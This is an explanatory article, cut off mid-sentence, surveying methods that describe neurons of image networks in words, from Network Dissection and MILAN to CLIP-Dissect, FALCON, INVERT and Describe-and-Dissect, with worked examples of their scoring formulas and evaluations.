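# Describing the neurons of image networks in natural language with multimodal models

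## What is a neuron in an image network, and what counts as describing it?

An image network is a neural network that takes a picture as input and returns, for example, the name of the object or the type of scene in it. Its neurons are the hidden units, arranged in layers between the input and the output. Training sets their weights, but nobody assigns them a role. Some still end up responding to things people have a word for, such as table lamps in a network trained to recognise places, or bicycle wheels in one trained to recognise objects. Describing a neuron means finding out what it responds to and putting that into words. People can do this well by looking at pictures, but a network has thousands of neurons and each one takes time. Researchers have been automating the work since 2017, and since 2022 they have increasingly used models that handle both images and text.

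### From a picture to one number

Most networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter slides over the output of the previous layer and computes one number at every position, which is high where the local pattern fits the weights. The numbers from one filter form a two-dimensional grid called a channel, and the layer outputs a stack of these channels. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has 256 channels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which traces a network's decisions back through its layers, assumes that a whole channel encodes one concept because its filter applies the same weights everywhere. Work on neuron description makes the same assumption when it uses "neuron" for a channel.

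Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a channel whose filter responds to pointed ears outputs a grid of numbers called an activation map. The map has a much lower resolution than the photograph, but its high values are roughly where the ears are.

Pooling can reduce a neuron's grid of values to one number per photograph, which makes it easier to rank thousands of photographs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the two usual kinds. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in a window, and average pooling takes the mean. Its example moves a 2 × 2 window across a 3 × 3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8. Maximum pooling gives 4, 5, 7 and 8 for the four window positions. Networks use small windows like this to shrink their maps. For neuron description, the window covers the whole map, so the same grid gives 8 with maximum pooling and 4 with average pooling. The result is the neuron's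 activation for the image.

The rule for reducing a map to one number can change how images rank. Suppose one image's 3 × 3 map holds a single 9 and eight 0s, and another's holds 3 in every position. The maximum ranks the first image higher (9 against 3), and the mean ranks the second higher (3 against 1). *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* compares the maximum with the sum, which ranks images as the mean does when all maps have the same size. Summing favours images that show the pattern in many places, though negative values elsewhere in the map can cancel the positive ones. The maximum favours images in which one small region matches the pattern very well, but a viewer may have trouble seeing which region it was. According to earlier work that the paper cites, sums are better for finding examples of simple patterns and maxima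 for more complex ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) normally uses the mean but switches to the maximum for a comparison with human-written labels.

A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it, and carries a vector of numbers for each patch from layer to layer. One coordinate of that vector corresponds to a channel. Its values across the patches form a map, and pooling reduces the map to one number. Many transformers also carry an extra vector for the whole image, and each of its coordinates is already a single number. Oikarinen and Weng tried their method on a transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Among the neurons near its output, those with the clearest descriptions responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although the labels named objects.

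An activation can be interpreted only by comparing it with other activations. To collect these, a researcher runs a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network. This dataset need not be the training set, and many methods do not require it to have labels. Sorting the images by activation identifies the top-activating ones, and most methods and most human judges use five to fifteen of these.

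Those images can only show what the dataset contains. Oikarinen and Weng demonstrated this with output neurons, whose meaning is known because each stands for one class. They took a network trained on ImageNet and ran it on CIFAR-100, a dataset with no pictures of birds. The neurons for "little blue heron" and "great white heron" responded most to pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, so a person captioning those pictures would have had no reason to write "heron". Their method still found the right birds, because it matches activation patterns against a list of words.

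### Network Dissection

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, judge that Network Dissection was probably the first automatic method for labelling the neurons of vision models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated every neuron as if it were meant to outline one kind of thing in a picture, then looked for the kind of thing the neuron outlined best.

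This requires images with outlines already drawn. Bau and colleagues merged several existing datasets into Broden, which has labels for objects, object parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while textures and scenes apply to whole images. One pixel can carry several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method runs every Broden image through the network and collects the neuron's full activation maps, without pooling. It then sets a threshold for that neuron so that only 0.5% of all positions in all maps exceed it. Next it enlarges each map to the size of the label mask by interpolation and marks the pixels at or above the threshold. The result is a black-and-white mask of where the neuron responds strongly. The score of neuron *k* for concept *c* is the intersection over union (IoU) of the neuron's masks *M* and the concept's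 label masks *L*, with pixel counts summed over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose the concept is "dog" and there are three images. In the first, the dog covers 20 pixels, the neuron's mask covers 10, and 8 pixels belong to both. The intersection is 8 and the union is 20 + 10 − 8 = 22. The second image has no dog, but the mask covers 6 pixels, which adds 0 to the intersection and 6 to the union. The third has a dog of 40 pixels that the mask misses entirely, which adds 0 to the intersection and 40 to the union. The score is 8 / (22 + 6 + 40) = 8/68, or about 0.12, lowered by both the false alarm in the second image and the miss in the third.

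The neuron is labelled with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is very low partly because the threshold on the map leaves a mask that covers only about 0.5% of all positions. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels in the dataset, even a mask that lies wholly inside it scores no more than about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many neurons count as detectors but not the order of the networks they compared. This stability supports comparisons between networks, but it is little evidence that a particular label with a score of 0.05 is right.

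Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each neuron, highlighting the regions that activated the neuron most strongly, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test covered AlexNet neurons for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. Bau and colleagues attributed the weak first-layer result to Broden's colour and texture words, which suited only a minority of those neurons.

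They also tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. A layer's output is a list of numbers. One can rotate it, so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones, and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the network's answers. If arbitrary mixtures were as meaningful as single neurons, they should be as easy to label. After a random rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. Individual neurons are therefore a better place to look for concepts than arbitrary mixtures, although many neurons in the original layer matched no concept or matched one poorly.

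The labels depend heavily on the probing dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on one scene-recognition network, using two different parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that passed the cut-off on both, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the supplement. The exact share depends on how strict one is, because some of the pairs listed as different are closely related, such as "car" and "bus" or "sea" and "boat". Others are unrelated, as with neuron 239, which was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, with a score of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with a score of 0.171.

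One possible explanation is that neuron 239 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each neuron on each dataset for the label it had received from the other, and usually found scores below 0.04. For neuron 239, "horse" scored 0.011 on ADE20k and "pool table" scored 0.0 on Pascal. These scores are weak evidence, because a dataset with very few pool tables would also produce a score near zero. The datasets differ a lot in content. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

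Network Dissection requires images that people have labelled pixel by pixel, which are expensive to make, and it can only assign concepts from a fixed set. Adding a concept to the set means labelling more pixels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, even if the concept is clear to a person. A neuron can also get an awkward label. Human annotators described one AlexNet neuron as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". CLIP-Dissect later removed the need for labelled images, and MILAN (2022) removed the fixed set, though it had to learn from human-written descriptions.

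### Four models that later methods borrow

Later methods replace the human labels with general-purpose models that other people have already trained.

CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space. As Oikarinen and Weng explain, it consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on pairs of images and texts. Training moves the vectors of a matching pair closer together and those of a mismatched pair further apart. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures how close they are. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. One can use CLIP to find which of 20,000 words best fits a photograph, without labelled examples of those words.

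A captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence about it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) uses one called BLIP, which learned from image–text pairs from the web, with a filter to discard bad captions. Its vocabulary is open, so it can write "a shark swimming in blue water" where a fixed set of labels might include only "fish".

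A language model reads and writes text. In the same work, GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the captions of a neuron's top-activating images and proposes several phrases for what most of them have in common. It does not receive the images, so it has no access to details that the captioning model left out.

Bai and colleagues use the image generator Stable Diffusion to make new images from each proposed phrase, and then measure how strongly the neuron responds to them.

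These models have access only to images, text and the neuron's activations, not to the weights of the network under study.

### What a description can claim

"Neuron 16 responds to underwater scenes" sounds like one statement, but it can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest reading is that the neuron's top-activating images share something, in this case an underwater setting. Anyone can check this by looking at the images, and most human evaluations test only this. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such a test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. Suppose a neuron responds only to Dalmatians. Raters would score the description "animals" highly because it fits all the neuron's top images, even though the neuron responds to no other animals.

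On a stronger reading, a description must cover what raises the neuron's activation across all images, not only the top few. In the first layer of a network that Oikarinen and Weng examined, CLIP-Dissect and human annotators both labelled neuron 16 "underwater", but Oikarinen and Weng think it probably responds to something closer to "blue". Similarly, a neuron labelled "zebra" was likely detecting stripes. The top images cannot settle such cases, because underwater photographs are blue and zebras are striped, but images of a blue wall or a striped shirt could. Bai and colleagues generate new images for this reason, to help distinguish a neuron that detects a concept from one that responds to something that merely accompanies the concept in the probing dataset.

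On the strongest reading, describing a neuron means saying what it contributes to the network's output. A neuron can respond reliably to blue even if later layers do not use that response. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* argues that an image that strongly activates a neuron does not necessarily represent the neuron's role in a prediction, and proposes choosing example images by relevance instead. To compute relevance, the method takes the network's score for one answer and passes it backwards layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution.

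A more direct test is to remove neurons and see what changes. Bai and colleagues did this with a network that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover. In one late layer, 41.65% of the neurons had descriptions involving "fishing". Removing all of them left the accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any of the ten classes. A plausible reason is that the probing dataset mixed satellite images with ordinary photographs, so a neuron could respond most to pictures of fishing without responding to any satellite image. Removing the 29.74% described as "pink" or "purple" cut the accuracy to 24.33%. This shows that the predictions depended on those neurons, but not whether they did so because the neurons detect those colors.

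## How did earlier methods remove the need for labelled images or a word list?

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect each removed only one of Network Dissection's two requirements, labelled images and a fixed word list. MILAN could write any phrase but was trained on tens of thousands of human descriptions. CLIP-Dissect, released in 2022 and published in 2023, needed no labelled images but could only pick words from a list. FALCON and INVERT, both from 2023, also kept a limited vocabulary and tried to choose from it more carefully.

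### MILAN: captions learned from people

One neuron in a scene-recognition network responded to patches of grass, but only when there were animals nearby. A list of objects may include "grass" and "animal", but probably not that combination. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) used this neuron as an example to introduce MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). MILAN treats description as a captioning problem. It collects pictures that strongly activate the neuron, then searches for a phrase that a person would use to describe what the pictures have in common.

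The collection of pictures is the neuron's exemplar set, which in principle holds every image region that activates the neuron above some threshold. In practice, MILAN uses the 15 top-activating images, each with a mask that marks where the activation map exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. This leaves out weaker activations and the neuron's behaviour on all other images.

To choose a phrase, MILAN uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a description *d* becomes once one has seen the exemplar set *E*:

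$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here *p(d | E)* is the probability that a person looking at these regions would write *d*, and *p(d)* is the probability that a person would write *d* regardless of the neuron. A phrase like "objects" fits almost every exemplar set, so its high *p(d)* counts against it.

At full strength, the second term led to clumsy phrases, because it also penalises ordinary words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduced its weight with a factor λ, which they set to 0.2:

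$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs' noses and has three candidate descriptions. The probabilities below are invented, and the last three columns give the score for different values of λ, using natural logarithms.

| Candidate description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
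| dog noses | 0.08 | 0.001 | −2.53 | **−1.14** | 4.38 |
| nose dog nose | 0.002 | 0.000001 | −6.21 | −3.45 | 7.60 |

With λ = 0, the method is plain captioning and "animals" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, "dog noses" scores highest because it is almost as likely as "animals" for these pictures and fifty times rarer in general. With λ = 1, the garbled phrase scores highest only because hardly anyone would write it.

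MILAN cannot score every possible phrase, so it uses beam search. This builds phrases of up to 15 words, one word at a time, and keeps the 50 most probable beginnings at each step. MILAN then ranks the 50 finished phrases with the weighted formula. Since the search uses only *p(d | E)*, the second term can promote a specific phrase only if the captioning model already gave it a fairly high probability.

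Two trained models supply the probabilities. The first is a captioning model adapted from Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that describes a single image. Hernandez and colleagues changed it to take all 15 images at once. An image classifier turns each image into a vector, giving most weight to the region inside the mask. The vector combines information from the classifier's early and late layers, so it covers colours and edges as well as objects. The captioning model then writes a phrase based on the 15 vectors. The second model, a small language model trained only on the text of the human descriptions, supplies *p(d)*.

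### The human descriptions behind MILAN

The captioning model needed training examples. Existing caption collections were unsuitable because each caption describes a whole scene in one image, while MILAN describes what regions of several images share. Hernandez and colleagues therefore built their own collection, MILANNOTATIONS. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and showed each neuron's masked images to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker summed up everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, which produced about 60,000 descriptions in total.

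Four of the networks are classifiers. They are AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet152, each with one version trained on ImageNet and another on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Two are versions of BigGAN, a network that generates images. The seventh is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet images without their labels.

Workers needed a good record on earlier tasks and had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for two neurons. They earned $0.08 for each description, which took about 30 seconds, or $9.60 an hour. At that rate, the whole collection took about 500 hours and cost $4,800 in pay. That is a modest sum for a research group, but using MILAN on very different images, such as X-rays, would probably require new descriptions.

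The answers described much more than a list of object names could, though people often disagreed about the same neuron. For one AlexNet neuron, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

### How well MILAN carried over to new networks

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all the networks except one, then compared its descriptions of the remaining network's neurons with those written by people. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the vectors a language model assigns to the words in two texts, so words with similar meanings count as partial matches. They also scored Network Dissection and its 2020 extension Compositional Explanations, which joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not", as well as MILAN's captioning model without the second term.

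| Network left out of training | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning only | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

For scale, the people who described these neurons agreed with one another at only 0.17 to 0.27 on the same measure.

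The comparison with the older methods probably favours MILAN, which had learned from the same pool of workers and wrote in their style, whereas Network Dissection gave a single word and Compositional Explanations gave a formula. The formulas scored near zero even though a formula can express more than a single word, which is a reason to treat the comparison with caution. Hernandez and colleagues attribute those scores to a smaller vocabulary and overly complex formulas. Captioning alone is a better baseline because it had the same training as MILAN. Adding the second term raised the score by between 0.01 and 0.08 over that baseline.

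Other tests left more than one network out of training. MILAN scored 0.28 when trained on AlexNet neurons and tested on ResNet152 neurons, and 0.35 in the other direction. Trained on all the convolutional networks and tested on the transformer, it scored 0.34. Moving between ImageNet and Places365 gave 0.30 and 0.33. It scored 0.34 when trained on classifiers and tested on image generators, and 0.27 in the other direction. This lowest score was still slightly above the 0.21 to 0.25 that Network Dissection scored on the same classifiers.

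All of these tests used only ImageNet and Places365, and the classifier inside the captioning model had also been trained on ImageNet. Hernandez and colleagues called the tests a sanity check and did not offer them as direct evidence that MILAN was reliable. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed the competing method CLIP-Dissect, later tested a version of MILAN trained only on Places365 networks. They judged that it struggled with concepts such as spiders in an ImageNet network. A version trained only on ImageNet networks labelled a bus neuron in a Places365 network "vehicles".

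Hernandez and colleagues also published examples of three kinds of failure. MILAN sometimes mislabelled unfamiliar concepts. People had described one AlexNet neuron as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", but MILAN called it "noodle dishes", apparently because of the brass instruments. Its descriptions could also be vague, such as "similar color patterns" for a BigGAN neuron that people labelled "sea life". It could also describe the surroundings instead of the highlighted region, as when it wrote "athletes" for a neuron in the transformer that responded to the crowd.

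Polysemantic neurons caused a related problem. When a neuron responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN described only the dogs. More generally, MILAN could in principle write anything, but it mostly wrote short, common phrases. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the people it had learned from, and it used about 1,000 different words across all the tests, compared with their 4,600.

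### CLIP-Dissect: no labels, but a list of words

CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP instead of human descriptions and needs no training of its own. It does need a concept set, for which Oikarinen and Weng normally used the 20,000 most common English words. Changing the set only requires editing a text file.

The method has three steps:

1. CLIP turns every image in the probing dataset and every word in the concept set into a vector. The dot product of each image vector with each word vector goes into a matrix *P*, with one row per image and one column per word.
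2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the neuron's activation for each one.
3. The method compares the neuron's list of activations with each column of *P* and picks the word whose column matches best.

With the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and 20,000 words, the matrix has a billion entries. But it does not depend on the network under study, so it has to be computed only once.

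The third step depends heavily on how one measures the match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the right answer is the class name. With cosine similarity between the activations and the column, they found the right name for only 15.9% of the neurons. They suspect this measure gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. With SoftWPMI, the measure they adopted, they found the right name for 95.0%.

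SoftWPMI uses the same idea as MILAN's weighted formula, but takes its probabilities from CLIP. It converts each row of *P* into probabilities that add up to 1, so that *p(t | x)* is the probability CLIP gives to word *t* for image *x*. A simpler version, WPMI, multiplies these probabilities over the neuron's 28 top-activating images, which gives a high result only if the word suits all of them. It then subtracts a penalty based on the average of this product across all neurons in the layer, so a word that suits every neuron's images scores badly. The penalty also makes a neuron's label depend partly on which other neurons are in the layer.

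WPMI has to fix in advance how many images represent the neuron, although the right number may differ between neurons. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a weight *w(x)*, the probability that it belongs among the neuron's examples. The weight falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 + w(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

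Here λ is 1, and *p(t)* is again an average over the neurons in the layer. An image contributes log *p(t | x)* if *w(x)* is 1, as in WPMI, and log 1, or 0, if *w(x)* is 0.

The weights also limit how much one odd image can lower a word's score. If CLIP gives a word a probability of one in a million for some image, that image lowers the word's score by 13.8 in WPMI. In SoftWPMI, it lowers the score by about 6.2 if it is the top image and by about 3.5 if it is the hundredth. Replacing WPMI with SoftWPMI raised accuracy on the output neurons from 87.0% to 95.0%.

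CLIP-Dissect was also much faster than its predecessors. Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on five layers of ResNet-50, using the same graphics card. CLIP-Dissect took 3 minutes and 50 seconds, and MILAN took 55 minutes and 30 seconds. Network Dissection took more than 4 hours, and Compositional Explanations took well over 14 hours.

The 95.0% figure comes from a test whose concept set was the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so the right answer was always among the options. Lists of ordinary English words lacked many of the exact class names, so Oikarinen and Weng instead measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name, using the cosine similarity of sentence vectors. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.42 with 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Network Dissection scored 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. CLIP-Dissect did better than both with every list, but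 changing the list affected the score more than changing the method.

A second test was more favourable to Network Dissection. It used a network trained on Places365 and only the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, Network Dissection's own dataset. CLIP-Dissect used the same names without the labels and got 58% right, compared with 44% for Network Dissection.

Results for hidden neurons were weaker. Two evaluators judged whether the label matched the ten top-activating images for 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. In a larger study, online workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. Randomly chosen words received 2.61, so the ratings alone make bad labels look better than they are. In both studies, labels fitted best in the earliest and latest layers. Some labels may have fitted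 poorly because a random neuron need not respond to anything with a simple name.

Unlike the older methods, CLIP-Dissect cannot tell which part of an image a neuron responded to, because it reduces each activation map to one number. For example, it did not detect that a neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 responded to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng also expected trouble with specialised pictures that CLIP handles badly, such as astronomical images. Because single-word descriptions were limiting, they tried joining pairs of words, using only the 100 best single words for each neuron to save time. They found the results promising but inconsistent.

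### FALCON: cropping and counterexamples

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, addressed both the missing location and the risk of labels that are true but too general. Their method, FALCON, first crops each strongly activating image to the region that matters most to the neuron. It finds this region with GradCAM, which uses gradients to locate the parts of an image that influence a chosen value. CLIP then matches each crop with the five closest captions from LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images. FALCON extracts the words and short phrases from these captions. To score each word, it takes the highest CLIP similarity between each image and the captions containing that word, then averages these values over the images.

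In one example, the top-activating images showed the komondor, a large dog with a white corded coat. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A caption based only on these images could easily have been just "white dog". To narrow the words down, FALCON looks for counterexamples, which are images that produce similar values in the other neurons of the layer but a low value in this one. These included other white dogs, so FALCON discarded "white" and "dog" and kept the remaining four words.

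Kalibhat and colleagues asked online workers to choose between the outputs of three methods for 115 neurons. The workers chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's description 13.5% and Network Dissection's label 0.1%. However, they were asked to pick the words that described the strongly activating images and did not describe the weakly activating ones. FALCON selects its words by the same criterion, while the other two methods do not use the weakly activating images.

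FALCON also covers only part of a network. It describes a neuron only if more than ten images activate it above a high threshold, and only about 20% of the neurons in the final layers studied met this requirement. In *CoSy* (2024), a later comparison of description methods, FALCON with its original settings could describe neurons only in layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet18. Some of the neurons that FALCON's requirement excluded were easier to interpret in pairs. In one network, a neuron responded to both mushrooms and coral. The images that also activated a second neuron showed only morel mushrooms, while those that also activated a third showed only coral.

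The output is still a few words, so a reader has to guess how they relate. Bai and colleagues add that cropping favours small details and can miss concepts that involve a whole scene.

### INVERT: logical combinations of labels

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, which keeps human labels so that it doesn't have to use a second model to explain the first. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and FALCON all use such a model, which is itself hard to explain. INVERT needs images labelled with what they contain, but the pixels don't have to be marked.

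INVERT scores a label by its AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the label activates the neuron more than a random image without it. Suppose two images with the label have activations of 5 and 2, and three without it have 4, 1 and 0. Of the six possible pairs, the image with the label has the higher activation in five, because 5 is higher than all three of the others and 2 is higher than two of them. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A neuron with no relation to the label would score about 0.5. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard statistical test, uses the same comparison of pairs, so INVERT can also report how likely such a result would be by chance. Network Dissection has no equivalent test for its scores, which are often very low.

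The method then combines labels with "and", "or" and "not", using beam search to find the combination with the highest AUC. This tends to produce very narrow descriptions, so the user can set a minimum share of images that a description must cover. For one ResNet18 neuron, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required at least 1%, the result was "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", which covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82. Neither description is more correct; the choice depends on whether one wants to know what the neuron distinguishes best or the wider range of things it tends to respond to.

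INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, against about 19% for Network Dissection. The test was hard for Network Dissection because these neurons have no activation map and Bykov and colleagues had to make rough masks from the boxes drawn around objects. On two networks that label individual pixels, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one network and 95.2% for both on the other.

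INVERT's result for another ResNet18 neuron depended on which labels were available. It first labelled the neuron "African chameleon". Researchers already knew that ImageNet classifiers can respond to Chinese watermarks, but ImageNet has no label for them. Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, with a new label for each set. INVERT then labelled the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

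## How can existing models write a description without training or a word list?

*Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) combines three existing models: one captions images, one summarises text and one generates images from text. It needs neither the human descriptions that MILAN uses nor the word list that CLIP-Dissect uses. The method captions a neuron's top-activating images, condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions and tests the candidates on synthetic images. Bai and colleagues published an extended version, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025. Some work since *Describe-and-Dissect* skips the captions and gives the images directly to one multimodal model, which takes both images and text as input.

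### A word list written by a language model

Zhao, Qian and colleagues had already used GPT-3 in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (October 2023). They still chose each description from a fixed list, but GPT-3 wrote the list. For every class in the network's training data, they asked GPT-3 for short phrases naming features that help to recognise that class in an image.

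One method finds which part of an image matters to a neuron by covering a small area of a top-activating image, running the network again and measuring how much the activation changes. It repeats this with the covered area in many different places, then averages the areas, giving more weight to those that changed the activation most. This average is made into a mask that keeps the important region and hides the rest. CLIP then compares the masked images with a list of candidate phrases, and the phrase with the highest average similarity becomes the description.

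These phrases can be much more specific than single words. One neuron in a vision transformer received the description "a clock face with numbers or markings", and a neuron in another network received "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado". When Zhao and colleagues switched off the avocado neuron, accuracy on the class "guacamole" fell by 84%, so the network seems to rely on that neuron to recognise guacamole.

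However, the list contains only what GPT-3 associates with the class names. For example, ImageNet classifiers can respond to Chinese watermarks, but a language model asked about 1,000 classes of objects is unlikely to mention them. Zhao and colleagues also give only examples of how their phrases compare with those of five human observers, which doesn't show how often the phrases are right.

### Adding crops to the probing dataset

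Describe-and-Dissect normally uses the ImageNet validation images and Broden, without their labels, as its probing dataset. A captioning model describes the most noticeable things in a photograph, but the neuron may respond only to a small part of it. For example, if a neuron responds to bicycle wheels, the captions may be about cyclists, streets and shops. Bai and colleagues therefore add crops of the regions where the neuron's activation map is high.

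They decide what counts as high with Otsu's method, a technique from 1979 for separating the foreground of an image from its background. It considers the possible thresholds for an activation map and keeps the one that maximises

$$\sigma^2 = W_b W_f (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

Here $W_b$ and $W_f$ are the shares of positions below and above the threshold, and $\mu_b$ and $\mu_f$ are the mean activations of those two groups. Suppose a 3 × 3 map holds six 1s, one 4 and two 10s. A threshold between 4 and 10 gives 7/9 × 2/9 × (1.43 − 10)², or about 12.7. A threshold between 1 and 4 gives 6/9 × 3/9 × (1 − 8)², or about 10.9. Otsu's method therefore picks the higher threshold, and only the two 10s count as foreground.

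Since the threshold adapts to each map, almost every map has some region above it, even if the neuron barely responds to the image. This probably does little harm because the method crops only the images that activate the neuron most.

A routine from OpenCV, an image-processing library, then traces the regions above the threshold and puts a box around each. The method cuts out the largest boxes, skipping any that overlap too much with an earlier crop. Bai and colleagues write that they measure overlap by intersection over union and set the limit to 4. That limit cannot be right, because intersection over union is at most 1, the value for two identical boxes, so a limit of 4 would never exclude anything. The number may be a slip for 0.4, or it may belong to another measure of overlap. The March 2024 version gives no value, so anyone who wants to reproduce the crops would need to check the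 released code.

The method adds the crops to the probing dataset and picks the top-activating images from both the crops and the whole images. It measures activation as the mean over a neuron's activation map, which favours crops when the neuron responds to something small. Suppose a map holds 8 in a quarter of its positions and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 2. Cropping the image to that quarter and enlarging it to full size could raise the mean to nearly 8, as long as the neuron responds to the enlarged pattern as strongly as before.

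Unlike FALCON, Describe-and-Dissect uses the whole images as well as crops. A very tight crop loses concepts that involve an entire scene and can confuse the captioning model. For one neuron in layer 3 of a ResNet-50, the crops were so tight that they could easily lead to wrong captions, and the whole images made it clearer that the neuron had to do with dogs. For a neuron in layer 1, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images also suggested something aquatic.

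Bai and colleagues count the second example as a success, but I would be more cautious about it if the neuron is so early in the network.

A neuron in the first layer may well respond to the colour itself, in which case the extra context makes the description richer but less accurate. Bai and colleagues support the cropping step only with selected examples and do not measure its effect.

### From captions to five candidates

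BLIP generates one caption for each top-activating image or crop. GPT-3.5 Turbo then shortens each caption, because BLIP often includes details unrelated to the neuron, and generates a label of one to five words for what the shortened captions have in common. Bai and colleagues ask for a label that fits most of the captions, not necessarily all, so one bad caption doesn't necessarily spoil it. This process produces five candidate descriptions for each neuron.

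The prompt includes two worked examples. In the first, the captions mention a girl on a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman, a red dress, a red Chevrolet and a red spool of cable, and the answer is "red-themed scenes". In the second, four captions describe textured backgrounds and one describes a white windmill with a red door. The answer is "multicolored textiles", which leaves out the windmill.

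These examples probably influence the wording of the descriptions. When Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the probing dataset, the labels included "dark-themed imagery", "blue-themed oceanic scenes", "green-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". GPT-3.5 did not have to choose from a word list, but a five-word limit and two examples restricted its wording more than the term "free-form" suggests.

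To see what the language model adds, Bai and colleagues tried using the BLIP captions themselves as candidate descriptions. One neuron was then described as "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its images, although their common feature was the colour orange. Other captions repeated nonsensical phrases. Each caption describes one picture, so a further step is needed to identify what several pictures share. MILAN learned to do this from human descriptions, while Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model without training it for the task.

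### Choosing a candidate with synthetic images

Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each of the five candidates. The network under study processes all fifty images, and the method ranks them by the neuron's activation, with rank 1 for the highest. These images can help distinguish between things that always appear together in the top-activating photographs, such as the color blue and underwater scenes.

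The method then gives each candidate *j* a score:

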